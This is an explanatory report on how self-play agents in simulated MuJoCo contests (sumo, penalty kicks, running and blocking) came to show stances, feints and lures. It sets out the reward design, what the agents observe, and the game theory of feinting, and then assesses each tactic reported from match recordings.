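# Feints, stances and lures learned by self-play in simulated physical contests

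## The simulated contests and how agents are trained for them

In self-play, a computer program trains for a contest by playing against current or earlier copies of itself, or against a partner that learns alongside it. After each batch of games, its behaviour shifts slightly towards whatever won. Researchers had already used self-play for backgammon and Go when Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to contests of balance and force in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They put pairs of simulated bodies into a sumo ring, a penalty shoot-out and two games of running and blocking, and for most of the training rewarded them only for the result of each contest.

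Some of the agents learned habits that look familiar from human sport. Humanoids in the sumo ring held a steady fighting stance. In another sumo run, an agent stepped aside at the ring's edge as its opponent charged. A kicker, once close to the ball, moved quickly left and right in front of the goalkeeper. In this report, a stance is the posture an agent holds while facing an opponent, including its height and the width of its support. A feint is a movement that looks like the start of one action, draws a reaction, and gives way to another action that exploits that reaction. A lure is behaviour that draws an opponent into a position or movement that harms it, such as a charge at the edge of a ring.

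Whether a tactic of this kind was intended or accidental depends partly on what "intended" means and partly on the setup: the rules, the rewards and what the agents could observe. This section starts with the setup.

### Policies, rewards and two-player games

An agent here is a simulated body together with a policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The policy is a neural network, a formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each motor in the body, and the agent draws its action from those curves, so it can move slightly differently in the same situation. Training depends on that randomness, because an agent that always did the same thing would never find better actions.

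A reward is a number that the training software computes from what happens in the match. Training looks for a policy that maximises the sum of γ^t r_t over all time steps t in a match, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, gives later rewards less weight. Bansal and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

A two-player game puts a second agent into the same world. Both act at every step, the next state depends on both actions, and each player has its own reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) later ran experiments on the same games and pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that if one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary one-player problem in which the opponent is part of the world. In self-play neither policy stays fixed for long, so each player's progress changes the problem the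 other has to solve. Bansal and colleagues rely on this to keep the difficulty about right throughout training.

### The simulator and the two bodies

The contests take place in MuJoCo, a physics engine whose name is short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". The user describes a scene of rigid parts, joints and motors, and one function then moves the whole scene forward by one time step, as MuJoCo's *Overview* explains. At each step the engine calculates the forces wherever parts touch, including friction, and it lets contacts give slightly instead of treating every surface as perfectly hard. The agents of 2017 were not given animations, so a shove or a stumble on screen results from the motors, gravity and contact.

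Both bodies are standard in this field. The ant has a torso and four legs. Each leg has two parts and two motor-driven hinges, one where it meets the torso and one halfway down. Gymnasium's *Ant*, the documentation page for the body in a current library of training environments, gives its height as 75 cm and its weight as 911 grams. An action consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, each setting the torque (turning force) at one hinge.

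The humanoid has 17 driven joints. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* lists three at the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow. The ankles, wrists and neck have no motors. A standing person corrects small wobbles with the ankles; this body has to do that work with its hips, knees, trunk and arms, which is worth remembering when its posture looks odd or, for that matter, when it looks expert. (The page describes the current version, and the model has changed slightly over the years.)

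Neither body has a command for "crouch" or "step left". In the standard ant environment, the policy chooses a new set of eight torques every 0.05 seconds, so a two-second manoeuvre consists of forty such choices. Anything a spectator would call a tactic is a pattern across many of these choices.

### The four games and their rewards

In Run to Goal, the players start face to face, with their goals on opposite sides of the world, and the first to reach its own goal wins. You Shall Not Pass uses the same world, but a runner tries to get across while a blocker tries to stop it without falling over. Sumo takes place in a round arena, where each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out with a goal 6 units wide. The code OpenAI released includes ant and humanoid versions of Run to Goal and Sumo; the other two games use humanoids.

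The competition reward, which arrives once, at the end of the match, is as follows.

| Game | Outcome | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | One player reaches its goal first | Winner +1000, loser −1000 |
| Run to Goal | Neither reaches its goal | −1000 each |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner gets across | Runner +1000, blocker −1000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner fails, blocker is standing at the end | Runner −1000, blocker +1000 |
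| You Shall Not Pass | Runner fails, blocker is not standing | Runner −1000, blocker 0 |
| Sumo | One player wins | Winner +1000, loser −1000 |
| Sumo | Draw | −1000 each |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker scores | Kicker +1000, goalkeeper −1000 |
| Kick and Defend | Goalkeeper succeeds | Kicker −1000; goalkeeper +1000, another +500 if it touched the ball, another +500 if it is still standing |

The goalkeeper also has to stay within 3 units of the goal. If it leaves that area the game ends and it gets −1000.

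Several of these numbers bear on tactics. A sumo draw is as bad as a defeat, so a player that merely holds its ground until time runs out gains nothing over one that loses. Gleave and colleagues add a detail about the original rules: if a player falls before its opponent has touched it, the match counts as a tie. A fighter therefore cannot win by standing still while its rival trips over its own feet. (Gleave and colleagues dropped this condition in their own experiments.)

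The blocker's score of zero is a milder penalty. A blocker that throws itself under the runner's legs and stays down avoids defeat, but it earns 1000 less than one that stops the runner and stays on its feet.

Bansal and colleagues gave the goalkeeper two bonuses, one for touching the ball and one for staying upright, because they found that these made the defending look more realistic. A save that earns both is worth +2000, twice as much as a save that earns neither. In this one game, then, the designers directly rewarded part of what a spectator would recognise as goalkeeping.

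Gleave and colleagues call these games zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, but with the original rewards this is true only of the plain wins. In a sumo draw, the two players' rewards add up to -2000, and the best possible save gives the goalkeeper 2000 and the kicker -1000.

### What the agents observe

Each agent's policy receives a list of numbers from the simulator, not a camera image. An ant receives its own joint angles, joint velocities and contact forces, along with its opponent's relative position and all of its opponent's joint angles. A humanoid also receives its own mass distribution, velocity and motor forces.

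In Sumo, the list also includes the orientation of the torso, each player's distance from the edge of the ring, and the time remaining. In Kick and Defend, it also includes the ball's position relative to the agent, the goal and the two goalposts. A sumo policy thus receives its opponent's distance from the edge as a direct input, which it would need for a lure at the edge.

The list does not include the opponent's joint velocities. Gleave and colleagues count 15 numbers describing the opponent's body for an ant and 24 for a humanoid. These counts match the full set of position values in the Gymnasium documentation: three for the torso's position, four for its orientation and one for each driven joint. The values describe a pose at one instant, so a single set of them can't show whether a raised leg is rising or falling.

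A network with memory can get around this by comparing the present pose with earlier ones. For Sumo and Kick and Defend, Bansal and colleagues used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with a 128-dimensional internal state that carries over from one time step to the next. For Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, they used plain networks with two layers of 128 units, which compute every action from the current observation alone. They chose LSTMs for the first two games because plain networks had not done well on them in early experiments.

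A runner in You Shall Not Pass therefore responds to where the blocker's body is and has almost no information about how it is moving, apart from what contact forces on the runner's own body happen to reveal. A goalkeeper has memory and could in principle register that the kicker has just swung left. But the training software passed corrections back through only ten time steps at a time, so it could not directly teach a policy to use anything older.

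### Training, step by step

A training run repeats one cycle many times. Parallel workers play matches with the current policy until they have gathered 409,600 time steps. For each action, the software then estimates whether the results that followed were better or worse than the usual results from that situation, which a separate network predicts. It makes this estimate from complete matches because the competition reward only arrives at the end. It then adjusts the policy, and the next cycle starts with the new one.

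The adjustment is a policy-gradient update, which makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable if they turned out worse. The version used is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, to get several rounds of updates out of each batch of play without making the policy much worse. PPO removes the incentive to move the probability of any action more than a set fraction, here 20 per cent, from its value when the batch began.

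A single win is weak evidence that any particular movement helped. A winning match contains hundreds of actions, most of which had little to do with the win, but training makes some of them more probable anyway. Training separates the movements that regularly precede wins from incidental ones only over very many matches, and how well it does so is an empirical question. This is one reason that a movement produced by training may not help an agent win.

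Training also depends on the choice of opponent. OpenAI describes a simple ball game in which one agent found its adversary at the top of the field and sent every ball to the bottom. The adversary eventually moved to the bottom and stayed there, and the two policies kept swinging back and forth. After hours of training, neither had learned anything useful. When Bansal and colleagues paired an agent with only the latest version of its rival, one side got far ahead. They instead load the opponent in each match with parameters from a randomly chosen earlier point in training, so a policy has to work against a range of past play. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Competitive Self Play*, adds that opponents could also come from other policies trained in parallel. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, where the two agents have different jobs, each job has its own network.

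That leaves the problem of getting started. A humanoid with random torques falls over at once, and a kicker that thrashes at random will practically never put a ball past a goalkeeper, so a reward for winning alone would give the software nothing to work with. Bansal and colleagues therefore begin with an exploration reward, paid at every step for basics, and fade it out. The reward at time step t is

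r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) I[t = T] R

where s_t is the exploration reward, R the competition reward from the table above, and T the last step of the match. The term I[t = T] equals 1 at that last step and 0 at all others. The weight α_t starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to 0, over 500 training cycles in most of the games and over 1000 in Kick and Defend.

The basics that s_t rewards depend on the game. In humanoid Sumo, s_t is +5 when the torso is at least 1.0 units above the ground and −5 when it is lower, minus the distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for large torques and hard impacts. OpenAI's account describes this as an existing reward for walking, with the speed term removed and a term for closeness to the centre added. Runners get credit for forward speed and for nearing the goal, and blockers for standing and for keeping the runner far from its goal. Kickers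 get credit for approaching the ball and for moving it towards the goal, and goalkeepers for standing in front of the goal while the ball is far from it.

To illustrate the effect of the fading with an invented example, suppose a sumo humanoid stands one unit from the centre throughout a 200-step match and loses 0.3 per step in penalties. Its exploration reward is 5 − 1 − 0.3 = 3.7 per step. The totals below ignore the discount factor.

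| α | From exploration | Total if it wins | Total if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| 0.9 | 666 | 766 | 566 |
| 0.5 | 370 | 870 | −130 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 974 | −826 |
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | −1000 |

At the start of training, agents are rewarded only for standing near the centre, and the result of the match doesn't count. By the time α has fallen to 0.9, winning is worth an extra 200 points, but a loser that stays on its feet until the end still scores well. That stops being true at around α = 0.57. At α = 0 only the result counts, so an agent can crouch, lean or leave the centre without losing points for it.

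Bansal and colleagues say that the exploration reward was present for only about 10 to 15 per cent of a typical run. Other published figures would put it at 15 to 30 per cent in the games with the shorter fade. That fade lasted 500 cycles of 409,600 steps, or about 205 million steps, and Gleave and colleagues report that the released policies had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million. By either estimate, the agents in these games spent most of their training on the competition reward alone.

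### Three senses of "intended"

Bansal and colleagues write that the agent "tried to fool" its charging opponent by sidestepping at the ring's edge. That phrase could be read as at least three separate claims.

It could be a claim about the designers. The sidestep is *intended by the designers* if they asked for it through the reward, the training data or a hand-made module. Examples include a bonus for dodging, recordings of human wrestlers that the agent had to imitate, or code that triggers a sidestep whenever an opponent closes in fast. The evidence is in what the designers wrote down, and it doesn't settle what goes on inside the agent.

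The claim could also be about the behaviour's history. The sidestep is *functional deception* if training kept it because it makes the opponent react wrongly, regardless of what the agent represents. This could begin with a few matches in which randomness in the torques carries an agent sideways just as a charger arrives. The charger keeps driving at the spot where the agent was and ends up out of the ring, and the agent receives +1000. The update makes those torques slightly more probable in similar situations, and after many cycles the sidestep becomes a habit. The opponent's mistake must be what earned the reward. If training instead kept the wide step because it steadies the body after a shove, it would not be functional deception, even though it would look the same on film and a charger would still occasionally go over the edge.

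The strongest claim is that the sidestep shows *represented intention*, meaning that the agent predicts the opponent's reaction during the match and selects the step because of that prediction. Some of the network's activity would have to represent the charger carrying on over the edge, and altering that activity would have to alter the step. A policy could win just as often against the same chargers without any such prediction, by mapping "opponent close, edge close" directly to the torques for a step to the left.

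A move can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. A programmer who hard-codes a dodge intends it, but the agent that carries it out need not represent anything about its opponent. Self-play could produce functional deception that nobody intended and that involves no forecast. A sidestep that fits none of the three senses is accidental, as when the agent loses its balance and lurches out of the way just as the charger arrives.

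## Game theory of feints and lures

Each player in these contests observes the other's body at every step, so it isn't obvious why a misleading movement should ever work. In differential games, both players continuously steer moving bodies, such as a pursuer and an evader. If each knows the other's position, goal and top speed, the best action usually depends only on where everything is at that moment. Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deception in Differential Games* that an opponent who plays this way ignores earlier movements, so those movements cannot lead it into a mistake.

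A feint therefore depends on something that this idealised picture leaves out. The simulated contests leave several openings.

### Momentum, delay and inference

Suppose, for illustration, that a goalkeeper needs 0.6 seconds to get its body across to one side of the goal, and the ball needs 0.4 seconds to arrive. The goalkeeper has to start moving 0.2 seconds before the kick, when it can see only the kicker's approach. Once its weight is moving left, it has no time to stop and come back. With a slower ball or a lighter body, it could wait for the shot and ignore the approach. Momentum also limits the kicker, who can't shoot to the other side after putting too much weight into a sway.

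In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, a pioneer of differential games, considers a sniper and an infantryman, an anti-aircraft gun and a plane, and a bomber and a ship. He argues that the central feature these contests share is a time lag between detecting the target and hitting it, which the target can use to make itself hard to predict.

Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* studies a simplified version of the ship and bomber game. The ship must move one unit left or right along a line at every step. The bomber has one bomb, which takes two steps to fall. When it lands, the ship will be two units to the left, two units to the right, or back where it was when the bomb was dropped.

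A ship that tosses a fair coin for each move has a 1/2 chance of being back where it started after two moves, so a bomber that aims there hits it with probability 1/2. The ship can do better by reversing direction with probability a at each move. After two moves it is then two units further along its old heading with probability (1 − a)², back where it started with probability a, and two units the other way with probability a(1 − a). The largest of these probabilities is smallest when (1 − a)² = a, which gives a = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. This is also the bomber's highest possible chance of a hit, wherever it aims and however long it waits.

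The ship in this game hides only its future moves. It goes straight more often than it turns, so its heading predicts its next move fairly well, which is why a turn can surprise the bomber.

Continuous movement makes delay harder to analyse. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) assumes that defenders know only where the attackers were a moment ago. It gives strategies for one attacker against one defender, proves that they form an equilibrium, and claims to be the first work to find optimal strategies for a delayed game of this type.

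The 2017 agents choose new torques at every step, so most of their delay comes from the mass of their bodies. But they must infer the opponent's joint velocities, which they do not observe, and guess its next action, as even a goalkeeper with memory must.

Simulated fighters may also need randomness because they act simultaneously. *Pursuit-Evasion Games with Incomplete Information in Discrete Time* (2007) cites a theorem by Martin that every perfect-information game in discrete steps has a nearly optimal strategy without randomness, given a mild condition on the payoffs. Perfect information means that the players take turns and see each other's moves. The theorem does not cover two simulated fighters, because they set their torques at the same time.

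### A kicker and a defender

An invented game shows what these openings lead to. A kicker sways to one side, then shoots either to that side (an honest sway) or to the other (a feint). The defender cannot wait for the shot, so it either follows the sway or moves the other way. The numbers are the kicker's chances of scoring.

| | Defender follows | Defender bets against |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.9 |
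| Feint | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Let p be the probability that the kicker feints. A defender that follows concedes 0.3(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.3 + 0.5p on average. A defender that bets against the sway concedes 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p. A good defender picks whichever is lower, so the kicker does best by choosing the p that makes the lower value as high as possible. The two values are equal at that point, p = 1/2, and the kicker scores 55% of the time.

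The same reasoning works for the defender. If it follows with probability q, an honest shot scores 0.9 − 0.6q and a feint scores 0.2 + 0.6q. These are equal at q = 7/12, again with a score of 0.55. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Strategies that randomise like this are called mixed strategies.

The feint works only because the sway is often honest. If the kicker feints on more than half of its approaches, the defender's best reply is to move opposite to every sway, and a feint then scores only 0.2. The defender's equilibrium strategy accounts for the exact feint rate and still follows the sway 7 times out of 12, because honest shots would score 0.9 if the defender always moved the opposite way.

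Suppose a feint against a follower scores 0.25 instead of 0.8, perhaps because a heavier leg weakens the shot after a reversed sway. Honest shots then score higher than feints against both kinds of defender, by 0.3 to 0.25 against a follower and 0.9 to 0.2 against one that goes the other way. The kicker therefore never feints, the defender always follows, and the score is 0.3.

As the payoff of a feint against a follower falls toward 0.3, the kicker feints more often, even though its overall score drops. At a payoff of 0.4, it feints three quarters of the time and scores 0.375 overall. A defender loses little by following a weak feint, so the kicker must feint more often to stop the defender from following every time. Just above 0.3 the kicker feints on about 86 per cent of approaches, and below 0.3 it stops feinting altogether. The frequency of a feint in match recordings is therefore a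 poor guide to how much it helps.

A lure at the edge of a sumo ring has much the same structure. An agent that charges wins if its opponent stands its ground, but leaves the ring if its opponent steps aside. Sidestepping works against agents that charge, and they charge because charging often works. Never attacking isn't safe either, because a draw is penalized as heavily as a defeat.

### How learning finds a feint, or goes round in circles

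Suppose each side in the kicker's game learns the best response to what the other did last. Against an honest kicker, the defender learns to follow, and the kicker's score drops to 0.3. The kicker then learns to feint and scores 0.8. The defender learns to bet against the sway, which lowers the score to 0.2. The kicker returns to honest shots and scores 0.9, the defender starts following again, and the cycle repeats.

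The two policies in OpenAI's ball game cycled in this way, repeatedly switching between the top and the bottom of the field, and researchers have measured similar cycling in other training runs. If the four phases last equally long, the kicker averages 0.55, which is the equilibrium score. But a copy of the kicker saved at any one point either always feints or never does, and an opponent that exploits this would hold its score to 0.2 or 0.3.

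Small steps don't remove the problem. With p and q as before, the kicker's average score is

S = 0.9 − 0.7p − 0.6q + 1.2pq.

Its slope in p is 1.2q − 0.7, so the kicker gains by feinting more whenever the defender follows more than 7 times in 12. The slope in q is 1.2p − 0.6, so the defender gains by following less whenever the kicker feints more than half the time. If both players follow these slopes at the same rate in tiny steps, p and q circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. With larger simultaneous steps, p and q move away from it.

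*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) classifies several training methods by the mixture of opponents that each new policy learns to beat. Iterated best response trains against only the latest finished opponent, independent reinforcement learning against an opponent that is learning at the same time, and fictitious play against all earlier opponents, weighted equally. Double oracle computes an equilibrium among the policies found so far and trains against that mixture. With exact best responses, it reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, but it may have to find every strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it needs all three moves because the only equilibrium plays each a third of the time.

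Under fictitious play, each player in the kicker's game chooses by counting the opponent's past moves. The defender follows as long as feints make up less than half of all past sways, and the kicker feints as long as defenders have followed more than 7 times in 12. Individual choices keep switching, but the long-run averages approach the equilibrium. Bansal and colleagues' practice of loading opponents from random earlier points in training loosely resembles fictitious play. However, their training updates policies in small steps and never computes an exact best response, so the convergence guarantee does not apply.

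Their policies may also be poorly suited to randomizing between feints and real attacks. Each motor command is drawn from a bell curve with a single peak, and fresh noise at every step tends to average out over a forty-step movement. To feint on half of its approaches, such a policy needs a small early difference, such as a slight lean, that can grow into either a feint or an attack.

A kicker can learn to feint through chance variation, as with the sidestep at the ring's edge, without any idea of what the defender believes. When an honest kicker faces a defender that always follows, its accidental shots to the other side score 0.8 instead of 0.3, so training makes them more probable. The defender's expectations affect the result only through the score. The resulting feint is functional deception, but it does not show that the network represents an intention to deceive, because a network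 that did predict the defender's reaction could learn the same feint and use it equally often.

### Hidden plans and hidden speeds

The kicker's only private information in this game is its next move. Much of the recent theory deals with a player that has lasting private information, such as its target or top speed, which the opponent has to infer from its movements.

*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two-sided contests in which only one side knows what it is playing for. It makes strong assumptions. Movement involves no chance, both sides see and remember all positions and controls, and the uninformed side knows the possible goals and their odds. The paper also assumes Isaacs' condition, which roughly means that neither side would gain by seeing the other's choice at a given instant before making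 its own. The kicker's game breaks this condition, because the kicker would score 0.3 if the defender saw the shot first, but 0.8 if the kicker saw the defender's choice first. When the condition holds and both sides know the goal, the contest has an equilibrium that needs no randomness.

One test case is Hexner's game, where a player tries to end up closer than its rival to a target that only the player knows. If the critical time falls within the match, the player first heads for the average of the possible targets, as if it did not know the true one, and then turns towards the real target. Another test case is a simulated American football play with 22 players, ten time steps and two secret plans, a run and a throw. In the solution, the attack hid its plan for the first half second, and in some plays it faked a move before going wide. For comparison, coaching analyses put this period of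 concealment at about one second. Tackles in the model smoothly blend the players' velocities, which is gentler than the contact in a sumo ring.

Concealment does not always help an attacker. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, uses a simplified football game to find the positions and beliefs in which an attacker should make random deceptive moves and those in which it should not.

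*On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) examines when an evader should stop hiding its type from a pursuer. It assumes linear motion, quadratic costs and two possible evader types, and restricts both players to simple feedback rules. Any equilibrium then has a phase in which both types move identically, followed by one in which the pursuer knows the evader's type, though either phase can have zero length. In the paper's example, the evader is 1.5 times as effective along one axis, and the pursuer doesn't know which. The pursuer starts with the stronger controls and loses that advantage halfway through. In all four versions computed, the evader did best by hiding its stronger axis for part of the game. The proof has a gap that matters for real opponents, because the evader chooses its plan before it learns its type and might prefer to break the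 plan afterwards. The paper also leaves open under what conditions such an equilibrium exists.

Shishika and colleagues study a game in which attackers can hide their top speed. A defender turns a turret to face two attackers that are trying to reach a circle around it. The defender knows that they share one of two possible top speeds, and can watch how fast they have moved so far. From some starting positions, turning towards one attacker first would stop both if they are slow and neither if they are fast, while turning the other way would stop exactly one in either case. The attackers can approach at the slow speed without risk, whatever their real limit, and the defender then has to guess, even though it can keep watching and change direction. From other positions, the turret can reach an angle that suits both cases before the defender has to choose, so hiding their speed doesn't help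 the attackers.

The same limit appears in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025), where a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn instantly. The pursuer estimates the evader's top speed from what it has seen. Mahapatra and colleagues prove that from some starting positions the evader never gains by starting slowly, and they report numerical evidence that from others a slow start delays capture.

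How well a feint works also depends on how suspicious the opponent is. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) models an attacker that can approach a fake goal and a defender that plans for this possibility, and solves for both players' strategies. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) studies an evader with a hidden target and a pursuer with hidden manoeuvrability. A player that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule could undo much of the effect of a misleading first impression. A clumsy pursuer could benefit from posing as more agile, but an agile one gained nothing by posing as clumsy.

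These theorems apply to the 2017 contests only by analogy, because the players have no hidden types. The humanoids are identical, so neither has a secret top speed, and the kicker isn't assigned a secret corner. The closest thing to a hidden type comes from the training schedule, because a policy faces a randomly chosen earlier version and doesn't know at the start which one.

### Deceiving an opponent that learns

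A kicker that alternates feints and honest sways can exploit a defender that counts past feints. The kicker starts with a feint. The defender has no history to go on, so it follows the sway, and the feint scores 0.8. Feints are now in the majority, so the defender moves against the next sway, which is honest and scores 0.9. The counts are then level, so the defender goes back to following and the pattern repeats. The kicker averages 0.85, far above the 0.55 it could get from any fixed mixture against a good defender. The extra 0.30 comes entirely from the order, since the kicker still feints half the time.

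Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study this kind of exploitation in general. They assume that the opponent's behaviour depends only on how often the deceiver has used each action, and in most of their results the deceiver knows the opponent's rule. Their main example is an opponent that always picks the action that would have done best against the deceiver's past actions. They define the deception bonus as the payoff from the best sequence of actions minus the payoff from the best fixed mixture announced in advance. In the alternating example, the bonus is 0.30 per shot.

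Their definition excludes ordinary equilibrium play, so a kicker that randomly feints half the time counts as unpredictable but not deceptive. Other researchers treat bluffing in simple poker models as deception even when it is purely random. The kicker's random feint is also deceptive under this report's definition of functional deception, because the kicker benefits when defenders follow the feint.

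Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bonus can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but that some games offer none, for instance when the opponent has one action that is best whatever the other player does. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the average bonus was much larger when one player's gain was the other's loss than when the two players' payoffs were independent. The best deceptive sequence can be calculated exactly when there are few actions, but in general even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Earlier work they cite identifies learning rules that allow no bonus, so not every opponent that learns can be exploited in this way.

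Ordinary self-play does not reward an agent for acting honestly in some matches so that a feint will work in later ones. In Bansal and colleagues' training, each update raises the reward within matches, and that reward does not include a match's effect on the rival's next update. A kicker could still make several honest sways and then feint within one match, if the goalkeeper's reactions depended on the earlier sways. But training could directly shape the agents' memory over only ten time steps, which leaves little room for such a sequence.

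## Tactics reported from match recordings

Feints and lures can help in theory, but whether the 2017 agents used any has to be judged from their matches, and most published descriptions of those come from people watching videos. Bansal and colleagues list the tactics in one paragraph of their paper and refer readers to a highlight reel. They add that runs with different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random number generator) often led to somewhat different behaviour. Each tactic on the list appeared in at least one run, but the paragraph doesn't give the number of runs or matches in which it appeared.

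### Fighting stances and head-butts

Humanoids in the sumo ring adopted what Bansal and colleagues call a stable fighting stance. According to Quartz's *When AI learns to sumo wrestle*, published the day their paper came out in October 2017, the agents lowered their heads and torsos and held their arms out to the sides, rather like human sumo wrestlers.

Simple mechanics explains why this posture helps. Suppose a rigid body stands with its weight centred between its feet, and an opponent pushes it horizontally with force F at height h. The push tends to turn the body about the far edge of its support, with a turning effect of Fh. The weight mg resists with a turning effect of mgb, where b is half the width of the support. The body starts to tip when the two are equal:

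F = mgb/h

The table applies this to an invented 40 kg body.

| Posture | b | h | Push that tips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, feet close together | 0.15 m | 1.0 m | 59 N |
| Lower | 0.15 m | 0.7 m | 84 N |
| Wider | 0.25 m | 1.0 m | 98 N |
| Lower and wider | 0.25 m | 0.7 m | 140 N |

Since h is the height of the push, crouching helps only if it makes the opponent push lower. Only the stance's width in the direction of the push matters, so standing with the feet side by side helps little against a shove to the chest.

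Leaning forward makes a fighter harder to tip backwards. If the upright body in the first row shifts its weight 0.10 m towards the opponent, the weight is 0.25 m from the rear edge of the support, and tipping the body backwards takes 98 N. But only 0.05 m of support is left in front, so a forward pull of about 20 N is now enough to topple it. A fighter that leans on its opponent therefore risks falling forwards if the opponent suddenly moves away.

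The designers partly asked for the stance, because the early exploration reward paid for standing near the centre of the ring. It did not pay for bent knees or spread feet, and it even worked against a deep crouch, because a torso below 1.0 units earned 10 points less per step than one above it. Standing steadily near the centre was thus intended by the designers, while the low, wide shape of the stance may have come from the later competition. (Gleave and colleagues later trained a sumo opponent that went lower still and knelt.)

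Another possible explanation is that this body, which has no ankle motors, needs bent legs and outstretched arms to keep its balance even when nothing is pushing it. A fair test would compare the sumo agent's posture with that of the same body trained only to stand still. Bansal and colleagues compared a sumo humanoid with one trained to walk, but they measured how long each stayed up in a simulated wind, not its posture.

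They also report that humanoids learned to knock opponents with their heads. By the tipping formula, an attacker needs less force at a higher point of contact. The upright body in the first row takes 59 N to topple at a height of 1.0 m, but only 45 N at 1.3 m. A simulated head also can't get hurt. The exploration reward included a tiny penalty for impacts, equal to 0.0000005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, with each force capped at 1. A hundred contact readings at the cap would have subtracted only 0.00005 points per step, compared with the 5 points for standing.

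Still, a fighter that leans forward leads with its head. Some of these head-butts may simply be what happens when two leaning bodies meet.

### Toppling with legs, hooking with arms

In Run to Goal, the ants blocked each other, stood firm against pushes and used their legs to topple the opponent. A horizontal push is a poor way to turn over such a wide, low body. Friction on the feet is at most μ times the ant's weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the feet are a distance b from the centre and the push is at height h, the ant slides before it tips when b/h is greater than μ. With b = 0.4 m and h = 0.3 m, μ would have to exceed 1.33 for the ant to tip.

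Lifting works better. If an ant gets a leg under the near side of its opponent, the opponent pivots on its far feet, and lifting takes a force of only half the opponent's weight, however wide the opponent stands. For a 911-gram ant, that is about 4.5 N.

Neither reward included a term for the opponent's balance, so the designers didn't directly reward toppling. But an overturned ant can't run to its goal, so the competition reward would favour any leg movement that regularly overturned the opponent. Toppling could also happen by accident. Two four-legged bodies running at each other will get their legs tangled, and an ordinary stride that lands under the opponent looks much like a deliberate trip. Bansal and colleagues don't report whether the leg moves differently when an opponent is within reach, which would help distinguish the two.

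Quartz reports that humanoids in the sumo game used their arms to hook opponents and move them towards the edge. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's own account mentions this. The humanoid has no working wrists or fingers, so a hook would have to be a bent elbow caught around the opponent. Arms held out for balance could catch an opponent in the same way.

### Ducking under a raised arm

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck and get across. The order suggests that the runner learned to duck in response to the raised hand. Deep ducking also lowered the runner's reward early in training, because its exploration reward contained the same 10-point difference between a torso above 1.0 units and one below it. This is consistent with ducking appearing late, although the paper doesn't report how low the runners ducked or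 when in training they started.

Ducking requires neither memory nor prediction, because a raised arm is visible in a single observation and training could link that observation directly to bending down.

The runner may not have responded to the arm. A runner that always ran bent over, perhaps because this made it harder to knock down, would pass under a raised arm in the same way. The blocker might likewise raise its arm to keep its balance. Recordings alone could do much to separate these possibilities by showing how the runner moves when the arm is down.

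### The sidestep at the edge

The sidestep and the fighting stance come from different sumo runs. In the sidestep run, one agent had learned to charge, and the other stepped out of its way at the edge of the ring.

A charger needs room to stop. If it moves as a rigid body, with its centre of mass at height c and its support reaching a distance b in front of that centre, it can slow down by at most gb/c before it pitches forward. With b = 0.15 m and c = 1.0 m, this limit is about 1.5 m/s², so a charger moving at 2 m/s needs about 1.4 m to stop. If it leans forward so that b falls to 0.05 m, it needs about 4 m. A humanoid that takes quick steps can brake harder, but near the edge it may still not have enough room. In that case, it will go over the edge if its opponent steps out of its path, whatever caused the step.

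The sumo agent that dodged may simply have been avoiding a collision. Bansal and colleagues report that agents with the same humanoid body tried to avoid each other in Run to Goal. A sumo agent with this habit would step away from a fast-approaching opponent anywhere in the ring, and at the edge the step would happen to win the match.

The sidestepping agent may also have been trying to get away from the edge. No reward term was specifically for sidestepping, but leaving the ring loses the match, and early in training the exploration reward also drew agents towards the centre. When an opponent charges from the middle of the ring, an agent near the edge has to go around it to get back to the centre.

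An agent that seems to be using a tactic may instead have lost its balance. A humanoid that takes a glancing blow or misplaces a foot may happen to stagger sideways at the right moment.

These explanations imply different behaviour. If the agent is avoiding collisions, it should also sidestep in the middle of the ring. If it is avoiding the edge, it should move inwards even when nobody charges. If it is staggering, its direction should vary a good deal and it should often fall. If training reinforced the sidestep because chargers run out of the ring, the sidestep should appear mainly when an opponent charges and the edge is close behind the agent.

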